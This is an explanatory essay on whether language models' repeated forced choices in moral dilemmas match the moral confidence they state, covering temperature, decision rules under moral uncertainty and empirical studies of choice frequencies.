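# Do language models choose in line with their stated moral confidence?

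## Moral credences, forced choices and why they are compared

When people ask a large language model a moral question, it can give a verdict and say how sure it is. Researchers can also make the model choose many times and check whether its choices are related to the confidence it stated.

In an invented example, a user describes a situation in which keeping a promise to a friend would leave a stranger in trouble, and asks how likely it is that breaking the promise is right. The model answers 60%. The user then describes the same situation in 20 new conversations, each time asking for one letter, A to break the promise or B to keep it. The model picks A all 20 times.

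Real studies come close to both parts of this example. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) includes a promise-breaking question among 78 moral dilemmas, which models answer on a scale from 1 to 7. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested four models on choices between, for example, many people and few, or young and old, running each case 100 times. In 302 of 576 combinations of model and case (52.4%), the model picked the same option all 100 times. The share was 63.9% for GPT-4o and 32.6% for Mistral Large. These figures count choices and don't show how sure the models would have said they were.

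### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. If someone draws a marble without looking from a bag of four red marbles and one blue, their credence that it will be red should be 0.8. A moral credence is a credence in a moral claim, such as "lying here is wrong" or "this moral theory is true".

Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" in a narrow sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it means uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts of the case. The 60% in the promise example could reflect doubt about how badly the stranger would fare, doubt about whether promises still bind when a stranger needs help, or both. A researcher who wants a purely moral credence has to fix the facts in the question. Philosophers also dispute whether numbers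 between 0 and 1 make sense for moral claims at all. Andrew Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* treats this as one of the three most serious worries about handling moral uncertainty like the factual kind. Models produce such numbers on request anyway, so researchers can at least test whether the models' choices match them.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. A forced choice is a task that requires the model to pick one of the listed options without abstaining. Choice frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model picks a given option. In the promise case, the model picked one option in all 20 runs, so that option's choice frequency is 1.0.

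Tests force a choice because models may otherwise choose a middle option. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism, every model offered a selfish, a balanced and a generous option picked the balanced one every time. The redesigned test had 17 scenarios, each with two options in random order, and asked for a single letter. This produced usable data, but the letter doesn't show whether the model would have taken a middle option.

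### Ways of reading a model's confidence

A researcher can measure a model's confidence in a moral claim by asking it for a number or a phrase such as "fairly confident". The researcher can also read the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, such as the label "A", as its next output, or ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

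*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probabilities exist by construction, whereas someone has to elicit or interpret every other signal. Users mostly see these other signals. One of them is hedging, which is language that expresses doubt or balance, whether or not the model's choices reflect it.

On factual questions, these methods do not agree well enough to be used interchangeably as measures of a single degree of belief. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a decision to answer or pass. In the decision task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank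 correlation between the number and the phrase was only 0.13, where 1 would mean that they put the questions in the same order. The correlation was 0.25 between the phrase and the decision, and slightly negative, at −0.07, between the number and the decision.

That last figure matters most here because passing is a choice. With a chance *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 2 points on average, so it beats passing only when *p* is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases. The correlation is weak partly because the stated numbers are bunched so close to the top of the scale that they can hardly be used to rank anything. The largest of these models also has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Still, the models' decisions often didn't match the confidence they stated on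 the same question, even though the questions had known answers.

Token probabilities have a different weakness, which is that they can change with the prompt even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models to factual questions fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context flipped which signal looked better calibrated, that is, closer to the actual share of right answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), another comparison on factual questions, found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items. A report that a model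 was 60% confident is therefore incomplete unless it also says how that confidence was measured.

### What temperature does to repeated answers

Repeated sampling depends on a setting, the temperature, that reshapes a model's token probabilities before the program draws from them. At temperature 1 it draws from the probabilities as they stand. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already likelier, and at 0 the program takes the likeliest option. With two options, if A has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it has probability

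p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

Suppose the model's token probability for A really is 0.6. The chance of seeing A 20 times in a row is then as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of A in one run | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | about 1 in 27,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | about 71% |
| 0 | 1.00 | certain |

Near temperature 0, then, a unanimous run shows which option was more probable but almost nothing about by how much. At temperature 1, the same run is strong evidence that the model gave that option a high probability, probably above 0.86. The formula assumes that the model answers with a letter immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the temperature also affects the reasoning, and the final letter can look near-certain because the reasoning has already determined it.

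*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports calculations of how answers to a moral questionnaire should spread at different temperatures, which agreed well with 50 repeated samples at three of those temperatures. The effect of temperature varies by model. In a simulated insider-trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), changing the temperature moved one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Even at a fixed temperature, violation rates differed by 3 to 10 points between batches of 300 runs.

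Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation between runs. *GYROval* (2026) cites a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. One-letter answers are steadier than long texts. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), agreement scores for repeated forced choices at temperature 0 ranged from 91.7% to 98.6% across eight models. But rewording the same dilemma changed the choice in 31 to 43% of cases. Running one wording twenty times can therefore make a choice look firmer than it is.

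Outside researchers cannot always set a model's temperature or see its token log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support token log-probabilities, though the user could still get some from GPT-5.1. Where neither tool is available, researchers can only ask the model and count its answers at whatever setting the developer chose.

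### What the 60% is about

The same figure can stand for the probability that the act is right, that a moral theory is true, or that the model will choose the act.

Credences in moral theories do not translate directly into credences about acts. *Accounting for Context* (2026) gives the example of a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they produce, and 0.4 in deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions. If both theories approve of breaking a particular promise, the credence that breaking it is right is 1, not 0.6. Suppose instead that someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that forbids breaking the promise and 0.3 in each of two other theories that require it. Someone who follows the theory with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call "My Favorite Theory", would keep the promise. Someone who chooses the act most likely to be right,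 a rule called "My Favorite Option", would break it, because the credence that breaking it is right is 0.6. Researchers who ask a model about theories and then count its acts therefore need some method of relating the two, and an apparent mismatch may come from the method they choose.

A model's forecast of its own behaviour is a separate measure, and so far a poor guide to what the model does. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behave in nine evaluations, including giving way to a user's pushback and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The evaluations are not moral dilemmas, though several have an obvious moral side. Predictions based only on a description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question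 about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. A model's prediction of how often it would break the promise therefore cannot replace a count of how often it does.

This distinction matters in the opening case because the user asked what was right. An agent that is 60% sure can choose the option it thinks is more likely to be right every time without being inconsistent. If the user had asked "how often would you break it?", an answer of 60% followed by breaking it 20 times out of 20 would have been a bad forecast.

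### Why the comparison matters

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence on factual questions against the correct answers, because about 60% of the claims it gives 60% confidence should be true. Moral questions have no agreed answers, so the model's choices are one of the few things researchers can compare with its stated confidence.

The AI company Anthropic has made moral uncertainty part of what it trains for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, describes the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It says Claude should recognize that "it's possible to try to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". (Metaethics asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.) Recognizing that one can try is a weaker requirement than having calibrated moral credences, but the passage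 also asks Claude to "try to act well given justified uncertainty". Under honesty, the document asks Claude not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and it counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach. Askell and colleagues add that they care less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its ethical practice. By that standard, it would not be enough for Claude to state a well-phrased 60% credence in a moral claim if that credence had no bearing on what Claude does.

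A model's choices could easily fail to match its stated moral confidence. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude at various stages of training, and *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude itself generates training data from it, including conversations and rankings of possible responses. Such data can teach a model to write well about moral uncertainty, but whether it also changes the model's forced choices is an empirical question. Some hedging may simply be a habit that training rewards. Anthropic itself tells readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and its models' behaviour.

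The concern is greater for a model than for a person deciding once whether to break a promise, because a model faces the same kind of case in a great many conversations. This is why the constitution describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". A user who is told that the model is 60% sure will probably assume the decision is a close call, but the model may make the same choice every time.

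There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. A proper test would ask a model for a numerical credence on a moral question, give it a forced choice on the same question many times, and repeat this across many questions. Few studies do this. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records both confidence and verdicts, but it covers only 31 responses from one small model to dilemmas about whether to intervene, for instance by pulling a lever. All 31 include a numerical confidence, but in one set of 16, 7 contain no definite choice to compare it with.

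Most of the evidence comes from less direct studies. Some count choices in moral dilemmas, and some record what models say alongside what they choose. Others use an expanded choice, which adds answers such as "equal", "depends" or "toss a coin" to the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that between 48.2% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences were neutral across 24 models when "equal" and "depends" were available. Other experiments use bets or the division of money or scarce goods, where a model can express a 60% credence through a graded response. The most direct tests of whether a reported probability guides a decision use factual questions, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to moral ones.

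## Which choices a stated moral credence should lead to

A model that gives a credence of 0.7 to "breaking this promise is right" could break the promise in every run, in most runs or in none, and be consistent in each case. Which of these to expect depends on the stakes, meaning how bad it would be to choose an option if it is wrong, and on the choice rule, which turns credences and stakes into a choice or into probabilities of choosing each option. Anyone who compares stated credences with choices has to assume something about both, even if only that the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

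### Three rules for a credence of 0.7

In this example, A is breaking the promise and B is keeping it. A right choice counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the two mistakes are equally bad. With a credence of 0.7 that A is right, the expected value is 0.7 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B, a difference of 0.4.

An agent that always chooses the likelier option picks A in 100% of runs. It would do the same with a credence of 0.51 or 0.99, so its choices show only which side of 0.5 its credence is on. An agent that uses probability matching picks each option as often as its credence in that option, which gives A 70% of the time. Softmax is a formula for noisy choosers, who pick an option more often the bigger its advantage:

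probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

Here d is the expected difference, which is 0.4 for the promise, and s is the agent's sensitivity to it. At a sensitivity of 0, the agent picks at random, and at very high sensitivities it almost always picks the better option. Under softmax, the agent in the promise example picks A about 69% of the time at a sensitivity of 2 and 98% at 10.

| Credence in A | Likelier option | Probability matching | Softmax, sensitivity 2 | Softmax, sensitivity 10 |
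|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Choices at a single credence often fit more than one of these rules. Matching and low-sensitivity softmax look the same at credences of 0.6 and 0.7 and differ only near 0 and 1. At 0.7, choosing the likelier option 98 times out of 100 fits both a high-sensitivity softmax rule and an agent that always tries to choose the likelier option but occasionally makes a mistake.

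People often match their guesses to the probabilities. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) cites an experiment by Koehler and James, who told participants that an urn held 30 green and 10 red marbles and found that matching predominated in their guesses. Matching lowers expected winnings. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) includes a card task in which seven of ten cards carry a 1 and three carry a 2. Someone reshuffles the deck ten times, and each correct guess about the top card earns an imaginary $100. On average, guessing 1 every time earns $700, while guessing 1 seven times and 2 three times earns $580.

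Matching is slightly easier to justify for a repeated moral question than for the card task. The cards change with each shuffle, but the answer to the promise question is the same in all 20 runs. An agent that always breaks the promise is therefore right either 20 times or never, while one that breaks it 14 times is right either 14 times or 6 times. Always breaking it still gives more right choices on average, 14 against 11.6, but an agent that badly wanted to avoid being wrong every time could have a reason to mix its choices.

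Current models may be unable to mix, meaning to choose at random with set probabilities, even when told to. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) instructed six models to choose one letter with a set probability and another letter otherwise. The task had no moral content, and the probability came from the instruction rather than from the model's own credence. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Three open-weight models did so in all but 46 of 11,520 replies. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

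A choice frequency of 100% is thus weak evidence that a model follows the likelier-option rule on principle, since these models produced nearly the same pattern even when instructed to choose differently. An even split can also mislead. Foster had the models play another game, and in one version they had no reason to prefer either option. The three commercial models chose whichever option came first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Foster swapped the order in half the prompts, so the totals came out near 50% even though the models were hardly mixing.

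### When one mistake is worse than the other

Now suppose that wrongly breaking the promise is five times as bad as wrongly keeping it. Give the lesser mistake a loss of 1 and the greater one a loss of 5. With a credence of 0.7 that breaking it is right, the expected losses are:

- A, breaking the promise: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5
- B, keeping the promise: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

An agent that minimises expected loss keeps the promise every time, even though it thinks breaking it is more likely than not to be right. It chooses A, breaking the promise, only when its credence in A passes 5/6, or about 0.83. In general, this threshold is the loss from wrongly choosing A divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly rejecting A.

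The other rules respond differently to the same change. An agent that always takes the likelier option still picks A in every run, and one that matches probabilities still picks it in 70% of runs. The expected difference is now −0.8, so a softmax agent's share of A choices drops from 69% to 17% at a sensitivity of 2, and from 98% to under 0.1% at a sensitivity of 10. A stated credence of 0.7 is therefore compatible with almost any choice frequency until the researcher fixes the rule and the stakes.

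### What philosophers recommend

Philosophers disagree about whether a morally uncertain agent should take stakes into account. The simplest view that ignores stakes is My Favorite Theory, on which the agent should follow the moral theory in which they have the highest credence. Gustafsson (2022) suggests in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people handle moral uncertainty this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and then trying to act accordingly.

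He illustrates the usual complaint with two options and two theories. Option A is worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while option B is worth 4 on both. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 in the first theory. Someone who follows My Favorite Theory picks A, because A is worth more on that theory. But the average value of A is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is less than B's 4. An agent that goes by averages therefore picks B unless its credence in the first theory is above 0.75.

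In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule they call Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means the strength of the reasons in favour of an option. For each option, the agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness on each moral theory by the agent's credence in that theory, and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total. In a forced choice between two options, this rule predicts that the agent will choose a given option either 0% or 100% of the time, except in ties, and the stakes determine the credence at which the choice switches.

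Part of MacAskill and colleagues' case is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. Someone who has never worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. Moral truths, if there are any, may be necessary in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who won't eat an animal that is a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if her decision about eating chicken depended on which it was. If they are right, a researcher predicting a model's choice needn't know how much of its 60% comes from doubt about the facts and how much from doubt about morality.

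The rule can favour an action even when credence in the moral view behind it is low. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. If wrongly keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as wrongly giving it away, then on the book's rough estimate a credence of 0.1 in Singer's conclusion is enough to favour giving. A model that stated a credence of 0.1 and gave every time would be following the rule.

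It can even favour an option that the agent is certain is wrong. Susan, another of the book's characters, is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters morally. One of her options is permissible if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, and the reverse is true of another. A third is slightly wrong either way. Someone who wants the best chance of acting rightly must pick one of the first two, but MacAskill and colleagues recommend the third as the best hedge. A forced choice between the first two options would not show this difference.

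Researchers also can't assume that a model always uses the same rule. *MET* (2026), which deals with moral reasoning in several languages, includes a prompt that has the model select the grounds for its judgement from a list. The options for moral uncertainty include reasoning only within the most defensible framework, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and maximin, which aims for the least harmful outcome. Changing the prompt could therefore change the model's choice without changing its credences.

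### When a tiny credence decides the choice

Critics of expected choiceworthiness worry about fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence controls the decision because the stakes are so high according to that theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. There is a 50% chance that four people are still in the left room, and one person is in plain sight in the right room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a deontological one, which treats saving a person in immediate danger as a nearly absolute duty.

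| Option | Utilitarian value (credence 0.99) | Deontological value (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although the theory in which it has 99% credence favours going left. Szabo and colleagues propose using a credence-weighted median instead of an average, which would send the robot left. They prove that the median version is not fanatical at all. But it also gives much less weight to stakes, and accounting for stakes was the reason for taking averages.

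Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a character called Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Taken at face value, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means letting the ten people die. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong. The averages are then undefined, so the rule gives no recommendation. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite values cause the same difficulty for factual uncertainty, for instance when someone gives a small credence to an infinitely good heaven, so the same solution should work for both. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution.

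In a forced-choice test, a model might refuse to lie in every scenario, whatever credence below 1 it states. A defender could still describe this as maximising expected choiceworthiness with an extreme weight on lying. I think this is a poor defence, but the choices alone can't rule it out.

### Comparing stakes across theories

Gustafsson's numbers put one theory's 5 and another's 4 on the same scale, but he points out that moral theories typically supply no exchange rate for doing this. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, while average utilitarianism ranks them by the average per person. One natural exchange rate treats a unit of total well-being as equal to a unit of average well-being. MacAskill and colleagues report an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average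 happiness. With that exchange rate, an agent should adopt the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that some comparisons between moral theories are easy. For example, two versions of utilitarianism may differ only on whether animals count, so it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value in both. Where no comparison is available, they rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values, and then average them.

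In a forced choice between two options, rescaling removes differences in how much is at stake under each theory. If a theory rates the options at x and y, the standard deviation of those ratings is half the gap between them. Dividing by it therefore always leaves a gap of 2, whether the decision is trivial or a matter of life and death under that theory. Each theory's influence then depends only on its credence, so the rule is equivalent to choosing the option more likely to be right.

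This follows only if the rescaling uses just the two options on offer. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) rescaled this way in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, an early attempt to program expected choiceworthiness. They fine-tuned language models on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics examples, gave the three theories equal credences, divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the available actions, and added the results. They would have preferred a broader, representative set of actions but found it hard to choose one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, rescaled over all the situations an agent might face, so a decision that is minor by a theory's own standards can still count for little. They also tried a voting scheme that gives each theory a budget of votes, but it can ignore stakes and can never select a compromise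 unless it is some theory's first choice.

An agent that avoids comparing values across theories can end up with a plan that is worse on every theory it considers, an objection that Gustafsson, who once defended My Favorite Theory, came to regard as decisive. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.7. It will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If it follows its favourite theory, it will take the first option whichever theory the paper supports. Whichever theory is true, the paper has a 0.7 chance of supporting it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 on each theory. Always taking the second option is worth 4 on each, so the agent's plan is worse on both theories, and showing this requires no comparison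 of values between them. The same argument applies to choosing the option most likely to be right and to rescaling by spread.

Each of the leading rules faces a serious objection, so a study that labels a model irrational for ignoring stakes, or for considering them, takes a side in an unresolved dispute.

### Why choices alone don't reveal a credence

Suppose a researcher sees only the choices, and the model keeps its promise 20 times out of 20. The model may have a low credence that breaking the promise is right, or it may have a credence of 0.7 and regard wrongly breaking a promise as five times as bad as wrongly keeping one. In the second case, the expected loss is 1.5 for breaking the promise and 0.7 for keeping it. An agent with a credence of about 0.32 and a loss of 2.2 for either mistake has the same expected losses, so the two agents will choose alike under any rule that uses only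 expected losses, including softmax, which gives them identical choice frequencies.

Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets it out in general form. An agent that maximises expected utility will make the same choices between acts if we change its credences in the possible states of the world in any way that sets none to zero, and divide its utilities in each state by the factor by which its credence in that state changed.

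His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She privately puts the chance of recovery at 10%. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks recovery is 90% likely. In fact, on these numbers, she values money 81 times as much if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her.

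For a bet on tomorrow's weather, it is usually harmless to assume that money is worth the same whatever the weather. A similar assumption isn't safe for moral choices, because the stakes of choosing A depend on whether A is wrong, and that is the claim the researcher wants to measure the model's credence in.

MacAskill and colleagues raise a related difficulty for simple non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express desires rather than beliefs. A desire has only one strength, but a moral judgement involves both how certain someone is and how important the matter is, and these can vary independently. For example, someone may be unsure that autonomy has great value but quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. How often a model chooses an option is likewise a single number that has to reflect both certainty and importance.

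If the model's stated credence is sincere and accurate, only the stakes remain unknown. Suppose a model states a credence of 0.7 that it should break the promise, but always keeps it. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, it must weight wrongly breaking the promise at least 7/3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as wrongly keeping it, which is plausible. At a stated credence of 0.99, the ratio must be at least 99, which is much less plausible for an ordinary promise, though perhaps not for killing someone. One mismatch therefore seldom refutes a stated credence, but it does show how much weight the model would have to give each error.

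Tsakas has a way to recover beliefs without knowing the stakes. The woman hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50% chance that this doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She then bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan, once supposing that her husband recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. Given either outcome, she has no personal stake in the doctor's competence, so her bets reveal her conditional beliefs, and her credence in recovery can be calculated from them. The method requires bets that can be settled once the husband's condition is known. Nobody can settle a bet about the wrongness of lying in that way, so moral studies have to keep the stakes constant, ask the model about them, or vary them deliberately.

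### What the rules have in common

With stakes held fixed, the rules for a single moral claim still agree that a higher credence in favour of an option should never make choosing it less likely. This condition, called monotonicity, doesn't depend on any particular rule or exchange rate. As the credence in A rises, the probability of choosing A jumps from 0% to 100% under two of the rules, at a credence of 0.5 for the likelier-option rule and at a point that depends on the stakes for expected choiceworthiness. The probability rises smoothly under matching and softmax, and stays constant under maximin, which disregards credences.

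A model would violate all of these rules if it broke its promise in 90% of runs when it gave a credence of 0.6 that doing so was right, but in 60% of runs when it gave a credence of 0.9, with equally serious consequences in both cases. A researcher could detect this pattern without knowing how bad the model considers either mistake, as long as that judgment is the same in both cases.

Holding the stakes fixed is difficult because, as an agent's credence changes, its remaining doubt can come to rest on a different moral view. Suppose wrongly keeping the promise has a loss of 1, and the agent has a credence of 0.7 in breaking it. If the other 0.3 rests on a view that treats a broken promise as a minor fault, also with a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 for breaking the promise and 0.7 for keeping it, so the agent breaks it. Now suppose the credence in breaking it rises to 0.8, but the remaining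 0.2 rests on a view that treats a broken promise as a grave wrong, with a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 1.0 for breaking the promise and 0.8 for keeping it, so the agent reasonably keeps it despite having become more confident in breaking it.

My Favorite Theory can also break the pattern when the credence concerns an act and several theories are in play. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.55 in utilitarianism, which favours A, and 0.45 in a rival that favours B. It chooses A. Its credences then shift to those in the earlier promise example, with 0.3 in each of two versions of utilitarianism that favour A and 0.4 in a theory that favours B. It now chooses B, although its credence that A is right has risen to 0.6. MacAskill and colleagues consider it a deep flaw that the choice depends on how one counts theories. Gustafsson replies that two theories should count as one only if the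 agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. His critics object that an agent could then follow a theory in which it has 2% credence, even though it has 1% credence in each of 98 close variants of another theory.

The credence should also be specific to the case at hand. *Accounting for Context* argues that the credence to give a theory can depend on the situation and even on the option, for example because a robot can foresee the results of entering one room better than another. If credences vary this way, an option can lose to one that every theory rates lower. A general question about utilitarianism is therefore a poor substitute for a question about the specific case, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend when a stranger is in trouble.

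A model that picks A in every run satisfies monotonicity whatever credences it states, so a pass means little unless both the credences and the choices vary. Few comparisons are possible when stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale, as it did on factual questions in the Qwen2.5 study. Researchers have developed formal tests of monotonicity for factual questions, where they can set the payoffs. For moral questions, even an informal test requires many cases with similar stakes and a wide range of stated credences.

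## How often models pick each option in moral dilemmas

Researchers who study moral choice in language models usually pose a dilemma many times, count the answers and treat the split as a sign of how certain the model is. They rarely ask the model to state its confidence. They have found that recent models make the same choice nearly every time in many dilemmas, but that the split depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

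### Measuring a split

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced measures that later studies have reused. They surveyed 28 models, all long since superseded, on scenarios with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of speeding up and hitting them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are wrong in some way. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die.

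Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model's reply expresses a given action, whatever the wording. There are too many possible replies to add up their probabilities, so Scherrer's team sampled replies at temperature 1 and estimated the action likelihood as the fraction that chose the action. To avoid depending on a single prompt, the team asked each question in three styles, with the actions in both orders, and averaged over the six resulting forms. For each high-ambiguity scenario, they took 10 samples per form, or 60 in all.

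From the action likelihood *p* they calculated entropy, which measures how evenly the choices are split:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same action and 1 if it picks each action half the time. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, almost the same as an even split, while an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 and a 99/1 split 0.08.

High entropy can come from the prompts as well as from the dilemma. A model that always takes whichever action comes first has an entropy of 1 when its choices are averaged over both orders, the same as a model that chooses at random. Question-form consistency distinguishes the two. It is 1 minus the average divergence between the choice probabilities under each question form and their average across forms. The random model scores 1, because its probabilities are the same under every form, and the model that always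 takes the first action scores 0. Scherrer and colleagues found both patterns in small models. Three from OpenAI changed their answers with the order and style of the question, while several from Google and BigScience gave mixed answers under every form.

Most models picked the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios and split their answers in high-ambiguity ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, were more decisive, with an average entropy of about 0.7 in the high-ambiguity scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues describe this as roughly an 80/20 split, but a model that split evenly on 70% of scenarios and always chose the same action in the rest would have the same average. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had made these models lean more firmly towards one action. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely on which action to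 take. For example, all four usually refused to help the mother die.

### Newer models rarely split

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reran part of this survey on 22 models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. It used 302 high-ambiguity scenarios in which exactly one action breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill", again with 60 samples each at temperature 1. Most models nearly always break the rule in some scenarios and nearly always follow it in others, so their rule-breaking frequencies form two peaks. In newer and larger models, such as GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, these peaks are sharp and lie near 0 and 1. In the median scenario, 19 of the 22 models break the rule less than half the time.

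An average over scenarios can hide these peaks. A model that always breaks the rule in half the scenarios and never breaks it in the other half has the same average as one that breaks it half the time in every scenario. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also calculate "boundary mass", the share of scenarios in which the choice frequency is close to 50%, for example between 40% and 60%.

The trend towards all-or-nothing choices is probably real, since older models had flatter distributions on the same scenarios. But the scoring may exaggerate it, because Sauter and Schirmer followed the 2023 survey in recording 50% for any form of a question to which a model gave no valid answer. This makes a refusal look like an even split. Llama-2-7B-Chat, their example of an older and less decisive model, also stood out for its refused or invalid answers.

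*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test using three short text dilemmas set in *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids. Each of 12 models answered each dilemma 118 times, weighing human interests against those of an android. In 20 of the 36 combinations of model and dilemma, at most one answer differed from the rest. The benchmark used a temperature of 0.3 for models that allow it to be set, which favours unanimity, but some models still gave split answers. In the dilemma about whether to kill an android for information that would protect humans, Gemma 3 27B chose to kill it in 38.1% of runs and Mistral Small 3.2 in 57.6%.

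Models also give firm verdicts on everyday conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. For 200 of the posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled each model 15 times at temperature 0.4 and calculated normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum for five options).

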